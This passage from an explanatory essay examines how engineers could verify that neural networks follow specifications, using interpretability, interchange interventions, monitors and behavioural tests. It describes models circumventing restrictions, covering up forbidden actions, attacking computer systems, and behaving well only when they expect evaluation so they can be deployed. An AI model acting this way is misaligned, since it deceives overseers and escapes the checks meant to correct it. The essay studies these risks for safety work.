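The researchers made progress on the largest of the three networks. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one position is left out. These are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons are mostly tangled together, and the researchers couldn't match most of the neurons to those in their design. So although they knew a good method for the task, they couldn't show how the trained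 network does it.

A later paper from ARC, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), reports a method that needs much less computation than random testing. It works for wide networks whose weights are still random, and extending it to trained networks would be much harder.

### Specifications written in prose

Every method so far assumes a specification that determines the right output for each input. Companies that deploy language models write much looser specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioral boundaries for Microsoft's in-house models.

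One of its rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), is that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. We can write this as a general instruction with an exception:

- If the model can finish the task within the rules, it finishes the task.
- Otherwise, it lets the task fail.

Suppose a model is fixing a bug and needs a file that it has no permission to open. For a part-by-part check of this rule, an engineer would have to find:

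1. An internal value for "the rules stand in the way". It would have to cover file permissions, spending limits and a user's instructions alike. If the model had a separate version for each, the engineer would have to find and check them all.
2. A step that uses this value to choose between carrying on and stopping.
3. Evidence that nothing else affects the choice, such as whether the model expects anyone to read its logs.

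Interchange interventions could test all three. The engineer would run the model on two versions of the task, one that permits opening the file and one that forbids it. Copying the value of "the rules stand in the way" from the version that forbids it into the one that permits it should make the model stop, even though it has permission. Copying that value in the other direction should make the model open the file. Copying the model's estimate of whether anyone is watching should not change its behavior.

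Even if these swaps worked, they wouldn't provide the kind of check that reduced 7,776 tests to 62. The inputs include every situation a user could describe, so the engineer couldn't list the values of each condition. The rule also doesn't define the correct output in every case. If the model finds a public copy of the forbidden file, readers might disagree about whether using it is a workaround, and a proof of correct outputs can't settle that disagreement.

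An engineer can make part of the rule precise, for example as "never open a file on this list". But a network can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong. Hara and Watanabe tested this by training small networks to reverse the arrows in a graph, or to make every arrow point both ways. In one condition, the software checked only some general properties of the right answer, such as that adding arrows to the input should never remove any from the output. When the violations it found were also used in training, all ten networks on each task passed the check, but four of the networks for the first task and eight for the second had learned the wrong rule. A network that always gives the same answer would also have passed.

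### What interpretability teams say they can do

A proof about a deployed model would probably need a complete explanation of how the model works, but the leading AI companies' interpretability teams have been moving away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value.

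Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

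Lindsey considers this urgent for two reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Models have also broken rules in practice, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

These tools could help with the rule about workarounds. If a monitor reported that a model had detected a restriction and was planning to get around it, the engineer would know that the model represented the restriction and ignored it. That would be valuable evidence about one event, but it wouldn't show that the model has a general part for the condition or uses the same part in other situations.

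Another option is to train networks that are easier to separate into parts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models similar in design to GPT-2, but trained so that the vast majority of their weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. This makes it easier to prove that a part is isolated, since a missing connection can't carry interference. But sparse connections don't guarantee that the parts will match a written rule.

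### Whether behavioral tests are enough

An engineer might reasonably test only the network's outputs and not examine its mechanisms. The specification concerns outputs, and a network can get them all right without mirroring the specification's logical structure, as the circular code does.

Testing also gives useful guarantees with little effort. If a network passes all of 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 of those situations. This works for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of its mechanism. The rules can even be written in prose, as long as people can agree on whether each answer was acceptable.

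The guarantee holds only for situations like those in the tests. Charton and Narayanan's best Collatz networks scored 99.7% but failed on every input that needed many steps. Hara and Watanabe found a similar problem in two networks that had to identify points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows. Each point in the graphs had a color, which should have made no difference. Both networks made no errors on the validation and test data, but the formulas extracted from them also required at least one point in the graph to be a color other than red, so the networks failed on graphs where every point was red. Hara and Watanabe discovered this by reading the formulas and only then constructed graphs that exposed it.

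A model that behaves well because it is being tested poses a more serious problem. *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's executive director, argues that current models already detect when people are evaluating them. A model whose only goal was wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and further training would reward this. Such a model might stop at the forbidden file in every test because it predicts that someone will check, and open the file once it predicts that nobody will.

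According to the same post, understanding mechanisms isn't yet a working alternative. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the result by analyzing how the model works. The director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before that point, so by his estimates those methods, including behavioral tests, will more likely than not remain workable in principle until then.

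Evidence from inside a deployed model is therefore most useful for questions that can't be settled by observing its behavior. The engineer doesn't need a complete account of the model to investigate whether its decision to stop depends on the restriction or on the expectation of being watched. Swapping each value separately could distinguish the two explanations, provided that the swaps change values the model uses.
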